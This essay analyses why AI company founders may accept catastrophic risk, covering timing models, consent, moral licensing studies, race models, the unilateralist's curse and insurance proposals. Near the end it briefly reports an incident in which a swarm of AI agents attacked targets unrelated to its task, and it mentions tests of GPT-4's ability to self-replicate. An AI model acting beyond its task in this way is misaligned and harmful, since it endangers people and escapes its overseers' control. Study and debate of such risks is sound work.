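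Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the effects on people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

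Suppose the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence, and another 1,400 with it if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

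Those limits assume a choice between building it now and never building it. In practice people can also wait while safety research lowers the risk, although some of them will die in the meantime. By Bostrom's equations it is worth waiting as long as the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07%) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the limit is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, people should wait about nine years, and starting from 20%, only about eight months. If research cuts it by just 1% a year, the limit is 69%, because waiting achieves so little.

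Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest soon after the first sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly. The paper's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shared the argument in the newsletter Import AI (2026).

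The two papers differ mainly in whose lives they count. If only living people count, each of them would lose a few decades through extinction, while many would lose everything through delay. Counting future generations as well makes the loss from extinction vastly larger, so that delay hardly matters. A founder who talks about humanity's whole future in space therefore has a strong reason to go slowly. A greater goal means a greater loss if the founder fails, unless someone else could still try again.

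Jones also found that giving the future more weight cut the acceptable risk for infinite consumption, from 7.1% to 3.1% when gamma was 2. But if AI also doubled lifespans, the acceptable risk rose to 91%, because future generations would live longer too and the population would grow faster. In a simpler example with the same number of births each year, the acceptable risk for doubling lifespans was 50%.

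Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity to take, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A founder who hopes to live for centuries might therefore accept a risk that someone thinking of their great-grandchildren would refuse.

Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* is easy to misuse. Bostrom writes that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm. In the online discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom also wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.

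### If we don't, someone else will

A founder can accept all these limits and still go ahead, arguing that otherwise someone more reckless would do the work. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, traces much of the industry to this kind of distrust. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but did not trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI did not trust OpenAI. Häggström also quotes Altman saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb.

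For the argument to be sound, the rival would have to build the technology anyway, and about as soon. The new company would have to be safer than the rival, stay safer under commercial pressure, and take the rival's place instead of adding another developer. Its arrival must also not make the others hurry so much that the gain in safety disappears.

An invented example shows how much depends on these conditions. Suppose a rival working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful founder whose own risk is 10% joins in, and the rival hurries, which raises its risk to 25%. If each is equally likely to finish first and only the first one matters, the overall risk is 17.5%, so the founder was right to join. But if the founder has overestimated how careful the new company is and its true risk is 18%, the overall risk is 21.5%, higher than if the founder had stayed out. If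 both companies release their systems and either one can independently cause the disaster, the overall risk is 32.5% even if the founder's own risk really is 10%.

Every rival can make the same argument. If five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong, though all five may be sincere. The argument also sets no absolute limit on risk, since a company only has to be safer than the alternative. If the most reckless developer had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the argument would justify a competitor with a 40% chance.

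Häggström compares companies that reason like this under market pressure to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Häggström answers the argument that China would go ahead regardless by saying that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. Whether competition leaves developers so little choice is a separate question.

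Founders who say they are building AI only because others would should, if they mean it, welcome a rule that stops everyone, and outsiders can check whether they do. Amodei's call for limits across the whole industry is consistent with that claim, as is Altman's suggestion, reported by Umoh, that the leading companies are discussing collective action. The possibility of collective action also weakens the founders' excuse, because if rivals can agree to slow down, it is no longer certain that someone else would build the technology anyway.

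A company that joined the race to make it safer should also be willing to slow down and use its lead to take precautions. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause, because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But the leading developers are at most a few months apart, so such a pause would be short.

### The people who never agreed

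Häggström's main example is a taxi that reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver asks the passengers, "Shall we try and jump it?" Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Altman deciding whether to release a new model. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but billions of lives are at stake, nobody knows the odds, and Altman, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people at risk.

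Bostrom's surgery comparison has the same problem. A surgeon needs the agreement of one patient, but humanity is made up of many people with different interests. Bostrom himself says that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner, while those who are young and comfortable have reason to wait. Even people who stand to gain on average may refuse a gamble. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

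Häggström says that consent to AI risk can't mean what consent means in a hospital. If everyone on Earth had a veto, no large project could ever go ahead, and any weaker arrangement would expose some people to risks they had refused. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and wrote in August 2025 that neither condition held.

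Someone who agrees with Bostrom could reply that a person dying of cancer hasn't consented to a pause either. This is a serious point, because delay also leads to deaths. But AI companies didn't cause that person's cancer, whereas they would have caused an AI catastrophe, and most people hold others more responsible for causing harm than for failing to prevent it. The reply is also no reason for a company's founder to be the one who chooses between the two groups.

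People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given 2% as the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in return for advanced AI. Aaronson calls this figure a "Faust parameter" and treats it as a personal judgement. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases, and the leading companies together would not take long to reach that number.

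### When the prize hides the odds

A very large prize can also stop a founder from checking the odds. In the opening section's example, with a loss of 4 and a benefit of 1, the chance of success had to be at least 80%, so it matters whether it is 90% or 30%. If the founder believes the benefit is 100, a 4% chance is enough, and the founder has no reason to find out which figure is right. If the benefit is really 1 and the chance 30%, going ahead has an expected value of 0.3 − 2.8 = −2.5, and the founder will not have noticed that the estimates of the benefit and the chance were wrong.

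Bostrom's 97% limit has the same weakness, because someone who relies on it will make the same choice whether the risk is 5% or 90%. The version that allows for waiting is much better, because a founder who relies on it should launch at once if they think the risk is 10% but wait for years if they think it is 50%, which gives them good reason to measure the risk carefully.

Häggström describes two occasions when people went ahead without having ruled out disaster. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists studied whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. In a report dated 1946, they wrote that this was very unlikely but that further work was highly desirable. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that the risks needed more research, and released the model. Neither disaster happened,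 but that doesn't show that the evidence was strong enough at the time.

Small errors in the odds can do just as much harm. If Jones's society runs its AI for 40 years because it believes the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, and the risk is actually 2%, its chance of extinction over that period is 55% instead of about 33%.

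## Whether working for a good cause makes people less careful

A great goal might also make founders and their staff less careful without anyone deciding that the goal justifies a risk. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for behaving worse after doing, or being associated with, something good. For example, someone who has just given blood might feel free to jump the queue at lunch. In an AI company founded to promote safety, people who think of themselves as the careful ones might check less often whether they are being careful.

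Moral licensing became a popular idea in psychology after 2001, but it has done badly when other researchers have repeated the experiments. Studies of workers and chief executives are more relevant to AI companies, but their findings conflict.

### Credits and credentials

Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, describe two explanations of moral licensing. In the credits explanation, a good deed raises people's opinion of themselves, so they can do a bad one and still feel decent. The two deeds need not be related, so a founder who has given a fortune to charity might feel entitled to skip a tedious safety test.

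According to the credentials explanation, people with a good record see their own doubtful acts more favorably. A founder who has published safety research for years might see a hurried release as responsible, reasoning that a reckless person would not have such a record. The effect occurs only if the record and the act concern the same subject and the act can be interpreted in more than one way.

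A founder who relies on moral credits knows that they are cutting a corner, so a frank colleague might shame them out of it. Moral credentials would be harder to deal with because the founder doesn't realize they are cutting one. Whether a model is safe enough to release is usually open to argument, and credentials should have the most influence on questions like that.

### The first experiments

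Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, asked Princeton students whether five insulting statements about women were right or wrong. Some students read statements about "most women", such as that most women are not really smart. Others read the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject. The first group rejected an average of 4.2 of the five statements, and the second rejected 2.5.

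The students then imagined that they ran a cement company and needed someone to bargain with building foremen. They rated whether the job suited a man or a woman better on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 strongly favored a man. Men who had read the "most" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for those who had read the "some" statements and 4.6 for those who had read none. After showing that they weren't sexist, men in the "most" group seem to have felt freer to give an answer that sounded sexist. Women's answers hardly differed between the groups, which Monin and Miller had not expected.

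Monin and Miller tested whether the sexist statements had simply put the men in a sexist frame of mind. They had other men rate how ambiguous the statements were, without the chance to reject any, and the effect disappeared. In another experiment, people with good credentials spoke more freely even to an audience that didn't know about those credentials, which suggests that they had reassured themselves as well as others.

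### What happened when others repeated them

Researchers later reported licensing in cheating, charitable giving and green shopping. To combine such different experiments, they divide the difference between the two groups' averages by how much individuals typically vary. Blanken and colleagues did this in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.31, meaning that the average person who has just done something good behaves worse than about 62% of people who haven't.

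That average was probably too high, because studies that find little or no effect often go unpublished. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed the data using two corrections for this. One reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which indicates no licensing.

Ferguson and colleagues pointed out that earlier reviews had included only experiments whose designers expected licensing. The reviews left out similar experiments in which one good deed led to another. For example, people who agreed to promote a blood drive were then more willing to give blood. When Ferguson's team combined both kinds of experiment, with 217 results from about 31,000 people, the average effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. They found licensing, at 0.25, in experiments that measured bad acts such as cheating, but not in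 those that measured whether people did less good. The credentials explanation doesn't easily account for this difference, because failing to give to charity is normally easier to excuse than cheating.

Repeating an experiment with more people tests the effect more directly. In 2016, a project involving many laboratories confirmed an effect from Monin and Miller's paper, but with an effect size of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated another of the original experiments online with 932 Americans. Giving people the chance to choose a candidate from a disadvantaged group had almost no effect on their later preferences about race. On gender, people given this chance later gave less prejudiced answers, the opposite of what licensing predicts.

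Any one experiment might be unrepresentative, so for *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) picked experiments at random from the published research. They published their methods in advance, then repeated the experiments online with two and a half times as many participants as the originals.

| What the experiments found | Original | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Good deeds led to worse behaviour | 73% | 8% |
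| Good deeds led to better behaviour | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The original studies found effects suspiciously often. Most were small, and the typical one had only a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported. Even if every reported effect had been real, about six in ten studies should have produced a clear result, but more than three quarters did.

The newest meta-analysis, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* by Rotella, Jung and colleagues, may explain some of the failures. It compared experiments in which participants knew someone would see what they did with experiments in which nobody was watching. Across 115 experiments with 21,770 people, the effect was 0.65 when people were observed and 0.13 when they were not. Correcting for unpublished results reduced these to 0.51 and about zero. In online experiments, including all those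 Donnelly's team ran, usually nobody is watching. Rotella and colleagues suggest that people who have already impressed others can behave slightly worse without losing their good reputation.

This evidence is weaker than a single experiment that varied only whether people were watched, because these experiments differed in other ways too. The corrected estimate for observed people is also very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from zero to 0.79.

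If Rotella's team is right, moral licensing should affect founders more than their engineers, because founders make their decisions in public. Outsiders may also be too forgiving. Ferguson and colleagues describe research by Effron and Monin (2010) in which observers gave people with a good record the benefit of the doubt for debatable acts, but condemned them as hypocrites for clear wrongdoing in the same area. Journalists and regulators might therefore be lenient with a safety-minded developer over a release with disputed risks, but not over a broken safety promise.

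Founding a company may also be a kind of good deed that doesn't lead to licensing. Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, concluded that people tend to keep behaving well when they connect a past good deed to their values, and to license themselves when they think about it concretely. Donnelly and colleagues list other research in which costly good deeds led to more good behaviour and free ones led to licensing, though they say the conditions are not well understood. Giving up a good job to work on AI safety is costly and closely tied to a person's values. Licensing seems more likely in small, concrete steps, such as when a team that has just finished a long safety report feels it has done its part and approves the next model with less scrutiny.

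### Charity and cheating at work

List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested moral licensing, the idea that doing good makes people feel freer to behave badly, on more than 1,500 online workers who didn't know they were in an experiment. When the employer advertised its support for charity, the share of workers who shirked rose by 24%, which would, for example, raise 25 in every 100 to 31.

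In an earlier version of the experiment, described in Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, workers transcribed images and received part of their pay in advance. They could cheat by keeping the advance and doing nothing, or by claiming that readable images were unreadable. Some of them read that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes. Cheating was most common when the employer said the donation was on the workers' behalf, with 30% more cheats than among workers who heard nothing about charity.

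In a follow-up, the employer moved part of the workers' wages to charity. Moving 5% raised cheating by 25%, and moving 29% raised it by 53%. The workers may have been retaliating for lower pay, so these figures are weaker evidence of licensing.

Burbano and Chiles (2018) found the opposite in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*. They hired 697 online workers to make five market-research calls each, and paid a bonus for every completed survey. The workers didn't know that Burbano and Chiles owned all the phone numbers and never answered, so any survey reported as completed was made up. Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold. Others read that customers got a second pair free. Burbano and Chiles also asked some workers in each group to sign a pledge to report their calls honestly.

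More than 60% of workers lied at least once. Workers at the charitable company falsely reported an average of 0.65 fewer of their five calls than those at the ordinary one, and the pledge reduced false reports by 0.54. Combining the two reduced false reports only slightly more than using one alone.

| | List and Momeni | Burbano and Chiles |
|---|---|---|
| Good cause | Donations to UNICEF, described to some workers as made on their behalf | Free glasses for children, given by the company |
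| Pay | Partly in advance | After the worker submitted a report |
| Ways to cheat | Keep the advance without finishing, or call readable images unreadable | Report calls not made, or invent survey answers |
| Effect of the good cause | More cheating | Fewer false reports of calls |

The most likely reason for the difference is who got the credit for the good deed. Workers who hear that a donation is partly theirs can feel that their good deed entitles them to slack off, while those who hear only that their employer is generous may feel that they owe it honesty. Burbano and Chiles note that in List and Momeni's working paper the effect was statistically significant only when the message mentioned acting on the workers' behalf. In their own survey of about 200 employees, people said they would feel worse about lying to a charitable employer, which also fits this explanation. But the pay differed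 too, and List and Momeni had paid in advance to tempt people to cheat.

Burbano and Chiles did find one sign of moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing good. Workers who said they volunteered for charities in their own time were more likely to misreport their phone calls. But the volunteering was self-reported, and people who boast of good deeds may also be more likely to lie about their calls.

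Ong and colleagues (2018) found that the direction of the effect depends on whether employees think their own work matters. An employer's good works encouraged employees who saw their work as important to do more than their jobs required. People who work on AI safety usually consider their work very important, so on this evidence a mission should make them more conscientious. But AI companies also tell staff that they are personally helping to make AI safe, which is closer to the message that made List and Momeni's workers cheat.

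A mission may also do harm if staff don't believe in it. In the survey by Burbano and Chiles, people who heard about the free glasses but doubted that the company was doing good said they would be more likely to lie to it than people who had heard nothing about charity. Chicago Booth reports a similar result from Cassar and Meier, who asked about 3,000 temporary workers to write advertising slogans. Without a donation, 61% completed a second set, compared with 52% when the employer promised money to Doctors Without Borders. Employees of an AI company could likewise become less honest or put in less effort if they came to see its mission as advertising.

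AI companies also use their missions to recruit, which most of these experiments avoided doing. Burbano and Chiles described the good cause only after workers had accepted the job, so that it couldn't affect who applied. When Hedblom, Hickman and List advertised a social purpose, 26% more people were interested, and those they hired worked faster and for longer. A developer that advertises its concern for safety probably attracts people who share that concern, which may improve its conduct more than any message they receive once hired.

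A mission can't replace supervision, however. The charitable message and the pledge both reduced false reports of calls, but neither reduced false claims for bonuses, which required workers to invent a stranger's answers and took money from the employer. Supervision may also have a drawback. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) found, in a later version of the experiment with monitoring, that messages about the company's values made workers feel they shared those values only when they weren't monitored. An AI developer would still be unwise to give up monitoring, because one serious lie about a dangerous model could outweigh a great deal of goodwill.

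### Companies with good reputations

In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) looked for licensing in 49 Fortune 500 companies. Companies that had done more good works later treated employees, customers or other groups more irresponsibly. The link was stronger when the chief executive made a point of appearing moral in public. This is what we would expect from Rotella's finding that licensing depends on an audience.

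With only 49 companies in the study, a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced the result. A company that expects bad publicity may also do good works beforehand to soften it, in which case the planned misconduct would have caused the good works. Still, this study is more relevant to the suspicion about AI founders than the laboratory experiments are, because it concerns leaders whose decisions affect many people. Several AI founders talk about their responsibility to humanity more than most chief executives do. That makes them resemble the executives for whom the link was stronger, but a founder who takes the danger seriously would also talk this way.

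### Doing wrong for the company's sake

An employee who believes in an AI company's mission might be more tempted to do wrong for the company's benefit, for example by playing down a worrying test result so that a release can go ahead. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) asked employees whether they would, for example, hide bad news about a product from customers or exaggerate how good it was. Employees who identified strongly with their employer were more willing, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours.

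AI companies give their staff a lot to be grateful for, including high pay, shares and a part in something they consider historic. By this account, the staff to worry about are those who feel both loyal and indebted. The employees in the research only reported what they would do, and few people admit to planning deception, so the real figures may be higher. The research also concerns loyalty to an employer rather than to a cause. An employee who cares more about safe AI than about the company has a reason to report a worrying test result.

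These studies measured biased hiring, unfinished transcription, invented phone calls and how companies treated the people who dealt with them. None measured how large a risk of catastrophe people will accept. Someone who would fake a survey for a small bonus might still refuse to release a model that could kill people.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by giving several hundred employees of AI companies the same invented test results for a new model and asking for the highest chance of serious harm at which they would still release it. Half would first describe their company's contributions to safety, and the other half would describe its products. If moral licensing affects these decisions, the first group should accept more risk. Some of the employees should expect to defend their answers to colleagues, since Rotella's results suggest that an anonymous online survey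 would find no effect.

### When staff speak up

A mission can make people speak out, as AI employees have publicly shown. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns. They asked the companies to support open criticism and let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading developers urged California's governor to sign a bill imposing safety duties on those companies, but he vetoed it.

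These people did the opposite of what licensing predicts. Working on a good cause seems to have made them demand more of their companies, at some risk to their careers. But the June letter suggests that the companies made dissent difficult. All four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously.

OpenAI's staff had written a very different letter in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and accused them of undermining the company's mission. These employees had been recruited for that mission, and they sided with Altman, a founder, against the board, which was responsible for protecting it.

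The employees who signed the letter probably had mixed motives. The board had given only a vague explanation for the dismissal, and many employees expected to profit from a planned sale of shares. It is also easier to sign a letter that supports the boss and that nearly all your colleagues are signing than one that criticises your employer. We therefore can't tell from the number of signatures whether the mission produces more loyalty than dissent.

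We also can't learn from the letters about people who signed neither kind. An employee who has never complained may have seen nothing wrong, may trust the company too much to look, or may be afraid to speak up. An anonymous survey could help separate these groups by asking staff at every developer whether they had noticed a safety problem in the past year and, if so, whether they had reported it. If a mission makes people speak up, a larger share of those who noticed a problem should have reported it at companies that use safety to recruit. If it makes them too trusting, staff at those companies should notice fewer problems than outside testers find.

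## Whether founders or competition drive the risk

Overconfidence, a great mission and moral licensing are all explanations that trace the risk to the people who run AI companies. A defender of the founders can answer that anyone in their job would do much the same. Pichai did not found Google, but his company competes with Altman's and Amodei's for the same customers, engineers and chips, and loses them if its models fall behind. A chief executive who held back a finished model for six months would see rivals release theirs, and the board might soon look for someone bolder. If competition drives the risk in this way, replacing every founder with a careful professional CEO would change very little.

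### A race with no reckless runners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this explanation mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

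Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its hostility to that rival. A team with a hostility of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with a hostility of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Cutting precautions makes a team more likely to win but makes winning worth less. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level.

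If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the safety level is the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and the hostility, capped at 1. With a maximum capability of 2, five teams and a hostility of 0.5, safety is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. The other cases have longer formulas, which give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2.

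| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

No team in the model is vain or mistaken about the danger, but five hostile teams still accept at least a 60% chance of disaster.

More hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is a race in which skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With a maximum capability of 5 and a hostility of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

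Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also adds to the danger. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead in capability divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a bigger lead takes more care. With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.6. The runner-up could win only by dropping its own safety below 0.3, and a win would then be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so the runner-up doesn't try to overtake.

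The model assumes a single race with one winner, and that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in practice several companies release similar AI models within months of each other. It also treats precautions only as a competitive disadvantage. Amodei (2026) disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

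That is a company head's account of his own company's influence, and the public record is less encouraging. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. We would expect this under the race model, and one of the four, Google DeepMind, answers to a professional CEO rather than a founder.

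### Putting an overconfident founder in the race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every team has accurate beliefs. Changing that assumption shows how personality and competition combine. In the race with five teams, a hostility of 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 20%. If every leader instead thinks the danger is a fifth smaller than it really is, cutting precautions seems less risky to all of them. They cut more, and once their choices settle again, the true chance of disaster is 45%, though the leaders believe it is 36%.

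A developer with no rivals could make the same mistake without causing harm, because it would gain nothing by cutting corners and would still choose complete safety. In this model, the founder's error matters only because of the race, which turns a modest error into a large one.

One mistaken founder can also raise the risk when every rival judges the danger correctly. Suppose four founders do so and keep their safety at 0.8, while a fifth thinks the danger is half its true size. Given that belief, the fifth's best choice is 0.55. The fifth then wins 32.5% of the time instead of 20%, and the overall chance of disaster rises to 28%. The other four would then have reason to cut their own precautions a little.

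Founders may also add to the hostility. A hired manager mostly minds losing sales to a rival, but someone who started a company because the existing ones seemed reckless may think a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. Raising hostility from 0.5 to 1 triples the danger in the five-team race. Commercial rivalry can also be bitter without founders, so they can't be blamed for all the hostility.

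### When one optimist is enough

The teams in the race model want to win, but people who care only about the common good can still do too much harm if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, each of 20 countries can cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide that it would be a mistake, but one disagrees and does it anyway. They call this the unilateralist's curse because the country that most overrates the action is the one that takes it.

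Suppose each of five actors has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful step to be safe, and they judge independently. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten actors, that chance rises to 65%. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each actor's chance of error and N is the number of actors.

AI developers do not judge independently, because they run some of the same safety tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. In the middle row of this table, each actor still has a 10% chance of error, but about half of that chance comes from a shared cause that misleads everyone.

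| Where the errors come from | At least one of five goes ahead | A majority wants to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor separately | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half shared, half separate | 28% | 5% |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make it less likely that somebody goes ahead by mistake, but they also make voting less useful as a safeguard. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors in this position hold a majority vote and abide by it, which works extremely well if their errors are independent but doesn't help if they all make the same one.

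One overconfident founder can greatly increase the risk. If four developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead and a fifth has a 50% chance, there is a 67% chance that at least one will do so, assuming their errors are independent. Replacing the fifth leader with someone as careful as the others would lower this to 41%, which is still about four times the risk with one careful developer.

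Bostrom and colleagues also describe a remedy that doesn't require a vote. A leader considering a step that everyone else has declined to take should treat their reluctance as evidence against it, and should go ahead only if the step looks clearly good, by a margin that grows with the number of others who could have taken it. This is hard for overconfident people, who see little reason to lower their own estimate of the step's value.

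Researchers have agreed to pause risky work before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped their research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers, and the moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. AI companies would find this harder, because a single refusal can spoil an agreement that needs everybody. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking a necessary pause pointless, the chance that at least one refuses is 41%.

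*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this problem, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most others with the same access presumably thought it wrong. They answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is a good one against a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker for an irreversible step, because the benefits of earlier mavericks would not make up for the harm.

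### The winner's curse and an insurance cure

Economists knew a version of this problem from auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes the winner's curse, which means that whoever wins an item at auction may have paid too much for it. Suppose an oil field is worth $100 million and bidders' estimates are typically off by $20 million in either direction. The highest estimate averages about $111 million with two bidders and about $123 million with five. A sensible bidder therefore offers less than their own estimate. AI companies are in a similar position when they commit billions to chips before knowing what the next model will earn, and the company that commits the most is likely to be among the most optimistic.

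In the law article *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout applies both curses to AI developers. Trout expects the winner's curse and overconfidence to bias decisions in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups. The unilateralist's curse applies to the industry's shared reputation, which one company's accident could ruin for all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Trout also points to a race for market share and the fact that a company can't pay for damage worth more than it owns. Trout therefore blames both founders and competition.

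Trout's remedy is compulsory insurance against catastrophes. An insurer that thinks a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of damage would charge at least $100 million a year. A founder who thinks the chance is 0.1% would consider $10 million fair, but would have to pay the insurer's price or persuade the insurer that the model is safer. Insurers could also inspect the company, refuse to cover it or demand precautions. The founder's confidence would no longer determine what the company pays for the risk, and rivals couldn't undercut a careful company by going uninsured.

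Insurance can also make companies careless, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout argues that it reduces harm only when the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect, and that a badly designed mandate would waste the opportunity. Trout proposes one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its customers), to cover a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The proposal would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure.

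The weak point is the premium, which would be as hard to estimate as p(doom) and which an insurer competing for business might set too low. A single insurer would remove that competition, but its one judgement would then apply to the whole industry, as in the bottom row of the table above. No insurer could pay out after an extinction, so the premium would reflect only smaller disasters. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which might gain from such a mandate, although it did not fund the research.

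### Leaders who asked for limits

The founders have asked for limits on themselves, which we would not expect if their appetite for risk were the main cause of the risk. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task.

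His plan had three steps. Anthropic would take one alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Limiting the pace of progress required cooperation from the other companies and help from government, and the last step required other countries, including China. A company caught in a race would behave this way, doing alone what it could without falling behind and asking for rules on the rest, but so would a company that wanted to look responsible without giving up much. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) warned that other forces were still pushing the companies to go faster.

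The companies had already attached conditions to earlier calls for a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that every call depended on several well-funded companies in several countries stopping together, on identical terms that others could verify. No company had promised to stop first or said what would start or end a pause.

At the end of November, Amodei proposed legislation that would bind every frontier developer. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and let the government block dangerous models. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version of the wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

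Some critics think the plan serves Anthropic. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a conservative commentary, raised the question of who would gain most from the rules, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford auditors and paperwork more easily than a small one, and a rule that slows everyone equally would preserve a leader's lead. But the waiting period counts against it, because it would apply to significantly more capable models and so might most often delay whichever company is in front.

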